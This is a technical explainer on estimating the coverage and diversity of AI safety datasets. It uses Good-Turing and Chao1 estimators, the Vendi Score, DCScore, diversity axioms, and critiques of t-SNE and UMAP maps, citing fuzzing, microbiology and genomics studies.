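Security researchers look for flaws with fuzzers, programs that feed another program enormous numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. If a week of fuzzing produces no crash, they want to know how likely the next input is to cause one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and the path it takes through the program's code as its species. The Good–Turing estimate then gives the probability that the next input takes a new path. An input that caused the first crash would count as a new species, so the estimate is also an upper bound on the probability that the next input causes a crash.

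Böhme found that the Good–Turing estimate moved smoothly, while the time since the fuzzer last found something new could swing by four orders of magnitude within seconds. A red team (people who try to make a model misbehave) that stops after a day without finding anything new is relying on the less stable measure.

Estimates of the total number of paths were less dependable. In one run on an image library, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths after 12 hours, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice, so the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408, so the earlier estimate, meant as a lower bound, was almost certainly too high. Chao1 is a lower bound only on average, and only for draws from a fixed source. This fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new code and mutates them further, so the probabilities change during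 the run.

Böhme's main experiment covered six programs, with ten runs of 100 hours on each. Chao1 came within 10% of the reference value in the first 12 hours for four programs and within 48 hours for the other two. But the reference value was the estimate at 100 hours, so the two were bound to agree in the end. A longer experiment on libxml2, a program that reads XML files, was a harder test. At 48 hours the fuzzer had found an average of 6,672 paths, an estimated 67% of the total, which implies a total of about 9,900. By 800 hours it had found 10,846, so the estimate was too low.

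Progress could also stall and then resume. In one run on the image library, the count levelled off near 2,000 paths, then jumped to about 2,500 after 65 hours. Such jumps can happen when a fuzzer finds a specific value that the program requires before it runs the next part of its code. Red-teaming could show the same pattern if someone discovers a new jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. A flat discovery curve may therefore reflect only the limits of the current method.

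At least one paper applies this approach directly to failures of AI systems. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not seen before. The bound is valid at every point during testing, so testers can check it as often as they like and stop at any time. It also held when a session could contain several failures, and when a failure counted as new only if the embedding of its description was different enough from all earlier ones. This is close to what a safety team needs before a release, though it concerns failures observed in tests rather than gaps in training data.

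### Where alignment data break the assumptions

The estimators assume independent draws from an unchanging source, sorted into fixed types. These assumptions roughly hold for requests picked at random from a service's logs, but not for a dataset that a curator assembles to fill a list of categories or that a language model expands from a few seed prompts.

Suppose the developer in the example has a model paraphrase every prompt once. Every type that occurred once now occurs twice, so $f_1$ is zero and the estimated coverage is 100%, even though the dataset contains no new types. Removing repetition has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low.

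| Version of the dataset | Prompts | Types | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated coverage | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 120 | 40 | 20 | 96% | 160 |
| Every prompt paraphrased once | 2,000 | 120 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 120 |
| One prompt kept per type | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0% | 7,200 |

All three versions contain the same 120 types and miss the same ones.

Microbiologists have run into this problem. They identify species from DNA sequences, and copying errors can look like rare new species, so some software discards every sequence that occurs only once. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, warn that Chao1 is meaningless after such cleaning. Keeping the errors also distorts the estimate. *PCR Biases Distort Bacterial and Archaeal Community Structure in Pyrosequencing Datasets* reports that spurious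 types severely inflated Chao1, and that removing them led to severe underestimates in uneven communities. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, estimate the true number of singletons from the types seen two, three and four times. Their method would not correct the estimate for the paraphrased dataset, where every count is even, so no type occurs three times.

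A better remedy is for the developer to treat each seed prompt and all its paraphrases as one sampling unit. Ecologists often cannot count the animals in a flock separately, so they record which species appear in each trap, plot or timed survey. Chao and Colwell describe a version of the estimator for such data, Chao2, which uses the number of species found in exactly one unit and the number found in exactly two. With seeds as the units, the counts would return to 40 and 20, and the estimates to 96% and 160. This works only if the developer has recorded which prompts came from which seed, and if the seeds themselves were independent draws.

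The definition of a type is harder to settle. Researchers without ready-made categories usually group prompts by similarity and have to choose how similar two prompts must be to count as the same type. The table shows invented but possible results for the same 1,000 prompts.

| Grouping | Types | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated coverage | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 30 | 4 | 4 | 99.6% | 32 |
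| Medium | 120 | 40 | 20 | 96% | 160 |
| Fine | 600 | 450 | 75 | 55% | about 1,950 |
| Every prompt its own type | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | about 500,000 |

A developer could report almost any coverage by moving the threshold, and biology offers no neutral setting. *Divergence thresholds and divergent biodiversity estimates*, a study of zooplankton, found that keeping sequences that occurred only once split some known species into several types, but in a few cases also revealed species that the researchers would otherwise have missed. A developer should therefore report results at several settings.

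Rarefaction does not remove this dependence. Kleine Bardenhorst, Vital and colleagues (2022) showed in *Richness estimation in microbiome data obtained from denoising pipelines* that cutting samples to equal size is inappropriate when the software that defines the types behaves differently on larger samples. Many text clustering methods also behave differently on larger samples, so someone comparing two datasets should cluster them together before drawing subsets of equal size.

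Even with sound types and independent draws, the estimates describe only the source of the data, not the conditions in which the model will operate. Böhme's results apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, if a language model refuses to write prompts about nerve agents, a dataset it generates could reach 100% estimated coverage without containing any of them.

A developer with logs of real use can measure a dataset's coverage of that use directly by drawing requests at random and checking how many belong to types in the dataset. If all of 1,000 sampled requests do, the share of all requests that don't is probably below 0.3%. For a service that receives a million requests a day, that could still mean nearly 3,000 uncovered requests daily. The sample also can't include attacks that nobody has tried yet. For rare and severe harms, developers still need a list of risks drawn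 up independently of the data.

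## How is diversity measured in text, where there are no species to count?

A biologist can usually say which species an animal belongs to, but prompts come without such labels. To measure the diversity of text, researchers either create types from words, clusters or assigned topics, or use the distances between embeddings. Most of their measures use only the dataset itself, so random noise can get a high score, as Friedman and Dieng (2023) point out in *The Vendi Score*. Developers can also inflate each measure in less obvious ways, with changes that would teach a model nothing.

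### Counting words

The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words ("types") divided by the total number of words. "How do I pick a lock? How do I pick a safe?" has twelve words, seven of them distinct, so its ratio is 0.58. Common words keep recurring as a text grows, which lowers the ratio, so deleting most of a dataset usually raises it.

N-gram diversity, or distinct-n, applies the same idea to runs of $n$ consecutive words:

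$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different runs of } n \text{ words}}{\text{total number of runs of } n \text{ words}}$$

The two questions contain ten two-word runs, six of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.6. Friedman and Dieng found that one sentence much longer than the rest can inflate this measure even if the others are nearly the same.

The compression ratio is the size of the dataset's file divided by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed it. Compression replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so a low ratio indicates diverse text. But gzip only finds repeats within the previous 32,000 characters or so, which is about 160 prompts of 200 characters each. Shuffling the dataset can move near-identical prompts further apart than this, which lowers the ratio and makes the dataset appear more diverse although its contents haven't changed.

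None of these measures can recognize a paraphrase, which is a good reason to start from embeddings instead.

### Distances between embeddings

The most common distance-based measure is the average over all pairs of items:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$, often one minus their cosine similarity. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges*, maximize this average for 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The average is 0.71 when the points are spread over the whole square, but it reaches its maximum of 0.91 when four points sit at each corner. Replacing ordinary prompts with copies of the most extreme ones can therefore raise the score.

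This problem also occurs in real data. Friedman and Dieng compared eight programs that generate molecules, using 2,500 molecules from each. One program produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, yet its average distance of 0.871 was among the highest, and higher than the original data's 0.855. The same program ranked last on their own measure, the Vendi Score.

Another option is to add up the distance from each item to its nearest neighbour, $\sum_i \min_{j \neq i} d_{ij}$. Exact duplicates add nothing to this sum, but it can still rank a less diverse dataset higher. A dataset of eight different points, each appearing twice, scores 0, while a dataset with 15 copies of one point and a single other point scores more than 0. Adding one line of gibberish, far from everything else, also raises the sum. NovelSum, a more recent distance-based measure, adjusts for how crowded each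 region is.

Facility location measures how well a dataset $S$ represents a larger pool $V$:

$$F(S) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{s \in S} \text{sim}(v, s)$$

The formula matches every item in the pool with the most similar item in the dataset and adds up the similarities. Because it needs a target pool, it measures coverage rather than diversity, and common kinds of request dominate the score. In a pool with 900 phishing requests and ten about biological weapons, a reworded phishing prompt that raises the best match for all 900 from 0.90 to 0.92 adds 18 to the score. The dataset's first prompt about biological weapons adds only 7 if it raises the best match for the ten from 0.2 to 0.9.

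### Clusters and labels

Researchers can also create types and then apply the ecologists' formulas. One method groups the embeddings with a clustering algorithm such as k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of $k$ centres, and then computes the entropy of the cluster sizes. The exponential of this entropy is a Hill number of order 1 and cannot exceed $k$, which the analyst chooses. A developer can raise the Hill number by adding paraphrases to the small clusters until all clusters are the same size.

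Alternatively, a language model can label each item, for example by topic or type of harm, and the entropy of the labels then measures diversity in place of the entropy of the clusters. Labels are easier to interpret than clusters, but they depend on the instructions given to the labeling model. If it can invent labels, "scam" and "fraud" may count as different types. One template, such as "Write a fake review of a ...", filled in with fifty products could also receive fifty product labels, even though a model trained on these items would learn much the same thing from each.

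### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng's Vendi Score is an effective number that needs no types. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of items and enter the results in a table $K$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Every item has a similarity of 1 to itself.
2. Divide every entry by $n$, so that the diagonal adds up to 1.
3. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of the result. Each one is the share of the collection that lies along one of $n$ perpendicular directions.
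4. Take the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The similarity function must never produce negative eigenvalues, a condition that cosine similarity meets. The eigenvalues then add up to 1, so they can stand in for the shares of species. If all items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If no two items have anything in common, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$. Friedman and Dieng applied the score to groups of five captions for the same photograph, with similarity based on shared runs of words. Captions by five people scored 4.88 on average, while captions generated by a model with a standard search method scored about 3.

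Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extended the score to a family with an order $q$:

$$\text{VS}_q = \left(\sum_{i} \lambda_i^q\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

They proved that when a collection consists of types that are completely distinct from one another, and the items within each type are identical, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the types' shares of the collection. The formula then gives the Hill numbers.

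As with Hill numbers, low orders are sensitive to rare items and high orders to common ones. Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*, computed Vendi scores for genetic sequences of the COVID-19 virus. At order 0.1, diversity fell when a new variant displaced the others, but at high orders it rose briefly while the old and new variants circulated together. They also computed Hill numbers using two official systems for naming variants, and the two systems gave different trends, which is an argument for measures that don't need predefined types.

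### Why two similarity-aware measures disagree

Suppose a dataset has ten items, and any two have a similarity of 0.9. Dividing the similarity table by ten gives 0.1 on the diagonal and 0.09 everywhere else. One eigenvalue is $0.1 + 9 \times 0.09 = 0.91$, for the direction that all ten items share. The other nine are each $0.1 - 0.09 = 0.01$. The entropy is $0.086 + 0.414 = 0.5$, so the Vendi Score is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. Leinster and Cobbold's diversity is only about 1.1, at every order.

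These eigenvalues equal the category shares of the lopsided dataset discussed earlier, so the Vendi scores at orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity are the same as its Hill numbers: 10, 1.65, 1.21 and 1.10.

Leinster and Cobbold's measure uses only each item's average similarity to the collection, which is 0.91. The Vendi Score also includes the directions in which items differ from one another, which correspond to the nine small eigenvalues. These make up only 9% of the total but supply 83% of the entropy. At order 2, Leinster and Cobbold's measure is the reciprocal of the average similarity, while the Vendi Score is the reciprocal of the average squared similarity. Squaring reduces a similarity of 0.9 to 0.81, so the items count as less alike in the Vendi Score.

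The better description is 1.1 if the ten items are paraphrases, but even 1.65 is too low if they are ten different tricks with similar wording. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, and infinite order for detecting duplicates. The low orders seem risky for datasets with many paraphrases, because the ten items already score 3.4 at order 0.5.

The Vendi Score has an advantage over Leinster and Cobbold's diversity when features of the data are correlated. Suppose each prompt is about either fraud or weapons, and is either a direct question or a role-play. Two prompts have a similarity of 1 if they share both features, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. One dataset has two direct questions about fraud and two role-plays about weapons. Another has one prompt for each of the four combinations. The average similarity is 0.5 in both, so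 Leinster and Cobbold's diversity is 2 for both. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second. The correlation matters because a model trained on the first dataset could learn to respond to the form of a request instead of its subject.

### How the analyst's choices change the score

The embedding model determines which differences count, and changing it can reverse a ranking. Friedman and Dieng compared bedroom pictures from two image generators, StyleGAN and ADM. StyleGAN's pictures had the higher Vendi Score with embeddings from an image-recognition network (8.76 against 7.97), but ADM's scored higher with raw pixels (3.27 against 3.09). G-Vendi replaces embeddings with gradients, which describe how training on each example would change a model.

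Text length affects embeddings as well as word counts. Many embedding models discard everything after a fixed length, often 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Two long conversations that begin the same way but end very differently may therefore get the same embedding.

The similarity function, also called a kernel, is a separate choice. Cosine similarity is a linear kernel, which means that it is an inner product of the embeddings themselves, scaled to length 1. The Gaussian kernel turns the distance between two embeddings into a similarity, at a scale $\sigma$ that the analyst picks:

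$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The scale matters as much here as it does for Leinster and Cobbold's measure. For example, ten texts all at a distance of 1 from one another have a Vendi Score of 9.4 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but 1.8 if $\sigma$ is 2.

With a linear kernel, the Vendi Score cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding, $d$, at any order, because the similarity matrix has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues. The limit was 2,048 in Friedman and Dieng's image experiments. With the 384-dimensional sentence embeddings that Su and colleagues used, even a million unrelated prompts could score no more than 384.

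A Gaussian kernel removes this ceiling, but then the score may keep growing with the sample. If every pair of items has a similarity of 0.9, ten items score 1.65, a hundred score 2.2 and a thousand score 2.8, even though the items are no less alike. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, proved that with cosine similarity, the necessary sample size grows in proportion to the embedding's dimension. On photographs with 768-dimensional embeddings, the cosine score had almost settled at 5,000 items, while the Gaussian score was still rising at 20,000. Paragraphs that a language model wrote about 100 countries showed the same pattern. Larger samples are hard to check because the computation needed to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of items.

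Ospanov and Farnia offer two remedies. One is to use order 2 or higher, for which they proved convergence with every kernel. Their formal guarantee is loose. If the measured order-2 score is 20 from 10,000 items, the guarantee places the true value between about 9 and 76, with 95% confidence. But in their experiments the order-2 score came close to its limit with fewer than 10,000 items, so it is much more reliable in practice than the guarantee suggests.

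The other remedy is a truncated Vendi Score, which keeps the $t$ largest eigenvalues and divides the remaining share equally among those $t$. The required sample size then grows in proportion to $t$, but $t$ becomes one more setting to report.

A simpler precaution is to compare datasets at equal size. Nielsen and colleagues had from a few hundred to tens of thousands of virus sequences per week, so they scored random subsets of 100 and averaged the results. They warn that this doesn't correct for uneven sampling, such as when laboratories collect too many sequences from one closely related cluster.

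### Axioms for diversity measures

Mironov and Prokhorenkova approached the choice of measure by asking which properties it should have. They considered datasets of a fixed size and proposed three axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** if some distances between items grow and none shrink, diversity rises.
- **Uniqueness:** replacing a duplicate with an item unlike any already present raises diversity.
- **Continuity:** tiny changes in distance do not make diversity jump.

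None of the 14 existing measures that Mironov and Prokhorenkova examined satisfies all three axioms. Average distance and Leinster-Cobbold diversity fail uniqueness, while nearest-neighbour distance and the Vendi Score fail both monotonicity and uniqueness. They constructed two measures that satisfy every axiom, but these are NP-hard to compute, which makes them impractical for large datasets.

One example against the Vendi Score uses three arrows in a plane and cosine similarity. Turning one arrow further away from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. This happens partly because reversing an arrow leaves the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix unchanged, so opposite directions count as the same. But *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with a Gaussian kernel, whose similarities are never negative. Two of the three distances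 between points stayed at 1 while the third grew from 1.76 to 1.99, and the Vendi Score fell.

Their example against uniqueness is more worrying for safety data. They start with two copies of one point and two of another, then move one copy slightly towards the other pair. The collection now has three different points instead of two, but its average distance and Vendi Score both fall. By analogy, replacing a duplicate of a plainly harmful request with a borderline one could lower a safety dataset's score, even though borderline cases may be just what the model needs.

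Ban and colleagues' own measure satisfies all three axioms for points in ordinary (Euclidean) space, which includes embeddings. It places a mound of volume 1 over each point and measures the total volume, counting overlaps once. Two points at a distance $r$ score

$$1 + \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + 4\sigma^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ again sets the scale. The score is 1 for duplicates and approaches 2 as the points separate. A randomized algorithm can approximate the measure in a time proportional to the number of items. Whether an efficient measure exists for arbitrary tables of distances is still an open question.

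Mironov and Prokhorenkova proved that a diversity measure satisfying the uniqueness and continuity axioms cannot depend on which items have duplicates. It must give a dataset with 100 copies each of ten prompts the same score as one with 991 copies of the first prompt and one copy of each of the others. Such a measure therefore cannot capture balance, one of Stirling's three components of diversity, so a developer who cares about balance should not reject a measure just because it fails these axioms. Gibberish also remains a problem, because adding any new point raises Ban and colleagues' measure.

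### DCScore and its "pseudo-truths"

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, propose a measure for text that language models generate. Their DCScore treats every item as a class of its own and asks how reliably a classifier could tell it from the others:

$$\text{DCScore} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{K_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{K_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Each fraction is the probability that the classifier assigns item $i$ to its own class. If all items are identical, every probability is $1/n$ and the score is 1, while the score approaches $n$ if all items are easy to tell apart. Lowering the constant $\tau$ makes smaller differences count more. For the ten items with a similarity of 0.9, DCScore is 1.1 if $\tau$ is 1, 2.3 if $\tau$ is 0.1 and almost exactly 10 if $\tau$ is 0.01.

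DCScore is closely related to the ecologists' measures. When every item has a similarity of 1 to itself, DCScore equals Leinster and Cobbold's diversity of order 0, with $e^{-(1-K_{ij})/\tau}$ as the similarity between items $i$ and $j$. Order 0 gives no weight to how common a type is. If $\tau$ is small enough, ten unrelated texts score about 10 whether each has 100 copies or one has 910 and the other nine have 10 each.

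On the same 6,000 generated movie reviews, DCScore was 5,937 and the Vendi Score was 11.3. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Vendi Score underestimates diversity, but nobody knows the true effective number of reviews. The scale of the embeddings probably explains much of the gap. With cosine similarity and $\tau = 1$, even 6,000 completely unrelated texts would have a DCScore of only about 2.7, so the inner products behind the 5,937 must have been much larger.

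To validate DCScore, Zhu and colleagues used three "pseudo-truths", or stand-ins for true diversity. The main one was generation temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks less probable words. They had two Llama 2 models write movie reviews and story endings at 21 temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, with and without an example in the prompt. Across the eight comparisons, the Spearman correlation between DCScore and temperature was 0.98 to 1.00. The Vendi Score did equally well, and distinct-n, which only counts runs of words, reached 0.97 to 0.99. Nearly every measure passed this test, so it can't be used to tell which one is best. The test was also narrow, because these three scores compared ten answers to the same prompt and averaged the results over prompts, while a training set also needs variety across prompts.

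The second stand-in was the judgement of three people, who compared datasets generated at six temperatures in pairs. Their rankings correlated with DCScore at 0.79 to 0.90, but with temperature itself at 0.92 to 0.98. They agreed least with DCScore when many texts began with the same words, which they tended to disregard. Safety datasets could have the same problem, because they often contain requests built from a shared template. The third stand-in was GPT-4's judgement, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.91.

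All three stand-ins concern how varied the texts are, not what a model learns from them. Raising the temperature far enough produces nonsense, which would look highly diverse by most of these measures but make poor training data. A higher temperature also doesn't add situations the prompts didn't call for. A measure could therefore track temperature perfectly and still fail to predict generalization.

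In their one experiment on trained models, Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize positive movie reviews, using reviews generated at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. Without examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 89.1% to 89.7% and 90.4% as DCScore rose from 482 to 1,745 and 2,082. With examples, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 73.2% and 73.4%. But a random score would put three datasets in the right order one time in six, and temperature alone predicts the same order. In the series with examples, the most diverse dataset gave the highest accuracy only after extra training. The test reviews also came from the same generated datasets as the training reviews, so the experiment did not measure out-of-distribution generalization.

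## What can a t-SNE or UMAP map show about a dataset's coverage?

Papers that introduce an alignment dataset often include a map in which each prompt is a dot, coloured by harm category or source. A projection algorithm, usually t-SNE or UMAP, reduces each prompt's embedding from hundreds of numbers to two coordinates. Readers tend to interpret a large area as variety, blank space as missing subjects, and overlapping colours as similarity between datasets.

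Blank space on a t-SNE or UMAP map doesn't show what a dataset is missing. Both algorithms place only the items they receive, so if a developer deletes every prompt about biological weapons and redraws the map, the other dots shift without leaving a hole. Coverage has to be measured against a target, so a map of one dataset can't show it. A developer could write prompts for each entry on a list of risks, add them to the map and look for any that have no dataset prompts nearby. This is better, but it still relies on distances that the map distorts.

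### How t-SNE places the dots

The method of van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, starts by turning distances into probabilities. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the embeddings of items $i$ and $j$, the probability that $i$ would pick $j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from item to item. The user chooses a single perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the width that gives each item's probabilities that perplexity. Perplexity is a Hill number of order 1, so here it is an effective number of neighbours. Typical values lie between 5 and 50. The algorithm then averages the probabilities in the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, which guarantees that even an item far from all the others has some weight.

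Next, t-SNE scatters the dots at random near the centre of the page and computes a similarity for each pair from their positions $y_i$ and $y_j$:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

Finally, it moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of numbers, $\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \ln(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. Each term has the weight $p_{ij}$, so separating true neighbours increases the mismatch a lot, while putting two unrelated items side by side increases it only a little. Two groups that touch on the map may therefore be unrelated.

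The formula for $q_{ij}$ has a "heavy tail", meaning that it falls slowly with distance. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has less room than a high-dimensional space. In ten dimensions, the space within a given distance of an item grows with the tenth power of that distance, but on a page it grows only with the square. An earlier version of the method used a bell curve, $\exp(-\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)$, and crowded the points together in the middle. Leaving aside the normalization, a pair with a tenth of the maximum similarity sits 1.5 units apart under the bell curve and 3 units apart under t-SNE. For a hundredth of the maximum, the distances are 2.1 and 9.9. t-SNE therefore places moderately different items very far apart, which opens wide gaps between groups.

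### How UMAP differs

*UMAP* (2018) describes a method that compares two weighted networks, one for the data and one for the map. It links each item to its nearest neighbours, whose number the user sets with `n_neighbors`, and gives each link the weight

$$v_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the distance from item $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. The algorithm chooses $\sigma_i$ so that every item's weights add up to the same total, then merges the two directions into $v_{ij} = v_{j|i} + v_{i|j} - v_{j|i}v_{i|j}$.

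On the map, the similarity of two dots is $w_{ij} = (1 + a\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^{2b})^{-1}$. The constants $a$ and $b$ follow from the other main setting, `min_dist`, which controls how tightly dots may pack. UMAP then moves the dots to reduce

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \left[ v_{ij}\ln\frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1-v_{ij})\ln\frac{1-v_{ij}}{1-w_{ij}} \right]$$

UMAP's loss has one term that pulls linked items together and another that pushes unlinked items apart. A low `n_neighbors` tends to produce many small clusters, while a high value captures more of the overall structure. `min_dist` controls how tightly points can be packed on the map but doesn't affect the graph built from the data, so how compact a cluster looks is partly the user's choice.

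In practice, UMAP computes the repulsion for only a random sample of pairs at each step, which changes the loss it optimizes. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) derived the effective loss in *On UMAP's true loss function* and found that the map is optimized to reproduce only which items are linked as nearest neighbours, not the weights of those links. A UMAP map therefore contains very little information about how far apart two groups are.

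### Why area and gaps mislead

In t-SNE, the probabilities depend on distances only through the ratio $d_{ij}/\sigma_i$. If a cluster is so isolated that its items' likely neighbours are all inside it, shrinking the cluster to a fortieth of its width shrinks $\sigma_i$ for each of its items by the same factor, so the probabilities and the picture stay the same. UMAP's $\sigma_i$ adapts in a similar way.

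*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) applied UMAP to two round clusters of 500 points each, one with ten times the spread of the other. In the resulting map, the clusters had similar sizes and densities. The original points were already two-dimensional, so the distortion can't have come from reducing the number of dimensions.

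Near-duplicates can make a dataset look extensive because the number of items affects how much area they cover on the map. If a dataset contains 500 paraphrases of one phishing request and 500 requests about different harms, the two sets could cover roughly equal areas. With 5,000 paraphrases, the phishing region would dominate the map.

Some of the gaps on a map must be false, because a plane has room for at most three points that are all equally far from one another. Ten unrelated harm categories that all differ equally would need nine dimensions. If ten dots are spaced evenly around a circle, opposite dots are 3.2 times as far apart as adjacent ones, and in any arrangement of ten dots the largest distance is at least twice the smallest. Some categories will therefore look related and others remote, although the data contain no such difference.

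Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, simulated 5,000 points in ten equidistant clusters. The t-SNE map showed some clusters in the middle and the others in a ring around them, an arrangement that does not exist in the data. Their alternative method finds clusters in the full space, draws each one separately, and then slides and rotates the finished drawings to match the distances between clusters as closely as possible. The drawings overlapped at first because the ring they formed had room for only about four of them. Doubling the target distances between clusters removed nearly all the overlap. This map cannot make ten clusters equidistant either, but the reader knows by what factor the analyst stretched the distances. The result depends on the initial clustering, so an analyst who splits one subject into two clusters will get two separate groups on the map.

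### Proofs about clusters and outliers

Theorists had already shown that t-SNE separates clusters on the map if they are round and far enough apart in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, asked the reverse question, whether separate clusters on the map imply separate clusters in the data. They measured separation with the silhouette score. For one item, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The item's score is

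$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the dataset's score is the average over all items. It runs from −1 to 1, with values near 0 when clusters are barely separate.

They proved that for any dataset with clusters of at least two items each, there is an "impostor" with the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity but a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from such data. The proof relies on adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance. This multiplies every term in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. For example, if all distances are 1 within clusters and 2 between them, the silhouette score is 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances turns 1 and 2 into 10.05 and 10.20, which lowers the score to 0.015 but doesn't change the map.

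An exact impostor generally needs only one dimension fewer than it has items, so 10,000 prompts with 384-dimensional embeddings can't form one. But independent noise in many dimensions has much the same effect, because it adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became almost equal as the dimensions increased, but the map looked the same. t-SNE may therefore help by removing noise that hides a real difference, though a reader who sees only the map can't tell how strong that difference was.

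A second theorem shows that t-SNE can be unstable. Any two maps that it can produce from the same number of items can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In these datasets, all items are nearly the same distance from each other, which is common in high dimensions.

A few badly placed points can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the average of all the others. In so many dimensions, most points are closer to the centre than to any other point, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and the two clusters on the map disappeared. When they repeated the test on embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles about five subjects, adding 220 central points could halve the map's silhouette score. Generic prompts that resemble all the others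 a little might also hide clusters in a map of safety data.

Outliers, by contrast, can look less isolated on a t-SNE map than they are. Bergam and colleagues measured how isolated an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty strip between it and the other items by the diameter of those items (or by 1 if the diameter is smaller). They proved that for a large dataset, this value can't exceed about 3.3 in any map on which t-SNE can settle, whatever the input. In their experiments it rarely exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 credit card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, left most of them separate. t-SNE could likewise place a safety dataset's only request about a nerve agent in the middle of a cluster about household chemicals.

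The theorems cover only t-SNE. In experiments, UMAP maps of a dataset and its near-impostor showed similar clusters in different positions, and a single central point disturbed UMAP's map less than t-SNE's.

### The dispute over maps in genetics

Biologists use these maps to display cells, with the activity of thousands of genes in place of an embedding. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average Jaccard distance (the share of the combined list that appears in only one of the two) was above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 neighbours in common. They also ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the map correlated at 0.4 or less with those in the full data. In small groups of cells that were equally far apart in the full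 data, the ratio of the longest distance to the shortest grew between 4-fold and 200-fold on the map.

Several of their results bear on comparisons between datasets. They examined cells from two groups of mouse embryos, one grown in the womb and one outside it. In one version of the data, the groups were well mixed in the full data but less mixed on the map. After a different scaling step, part of the data was completely unmixed, yet the map showed the groups blended together. At one `n_neighbors` setting, some populations of cells seemed to exist in only one group, which an analyst would have called a coverage gap, but at another setting they appeared in regions shared by both groups.

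Chari and Pachter also placed evenly scattered random points on a UMAP map they had fitted to real cells, and the points took on the shape of the real data. A new dataset added to an existing map could therefore land among the old prompts even if it resembles none of them.

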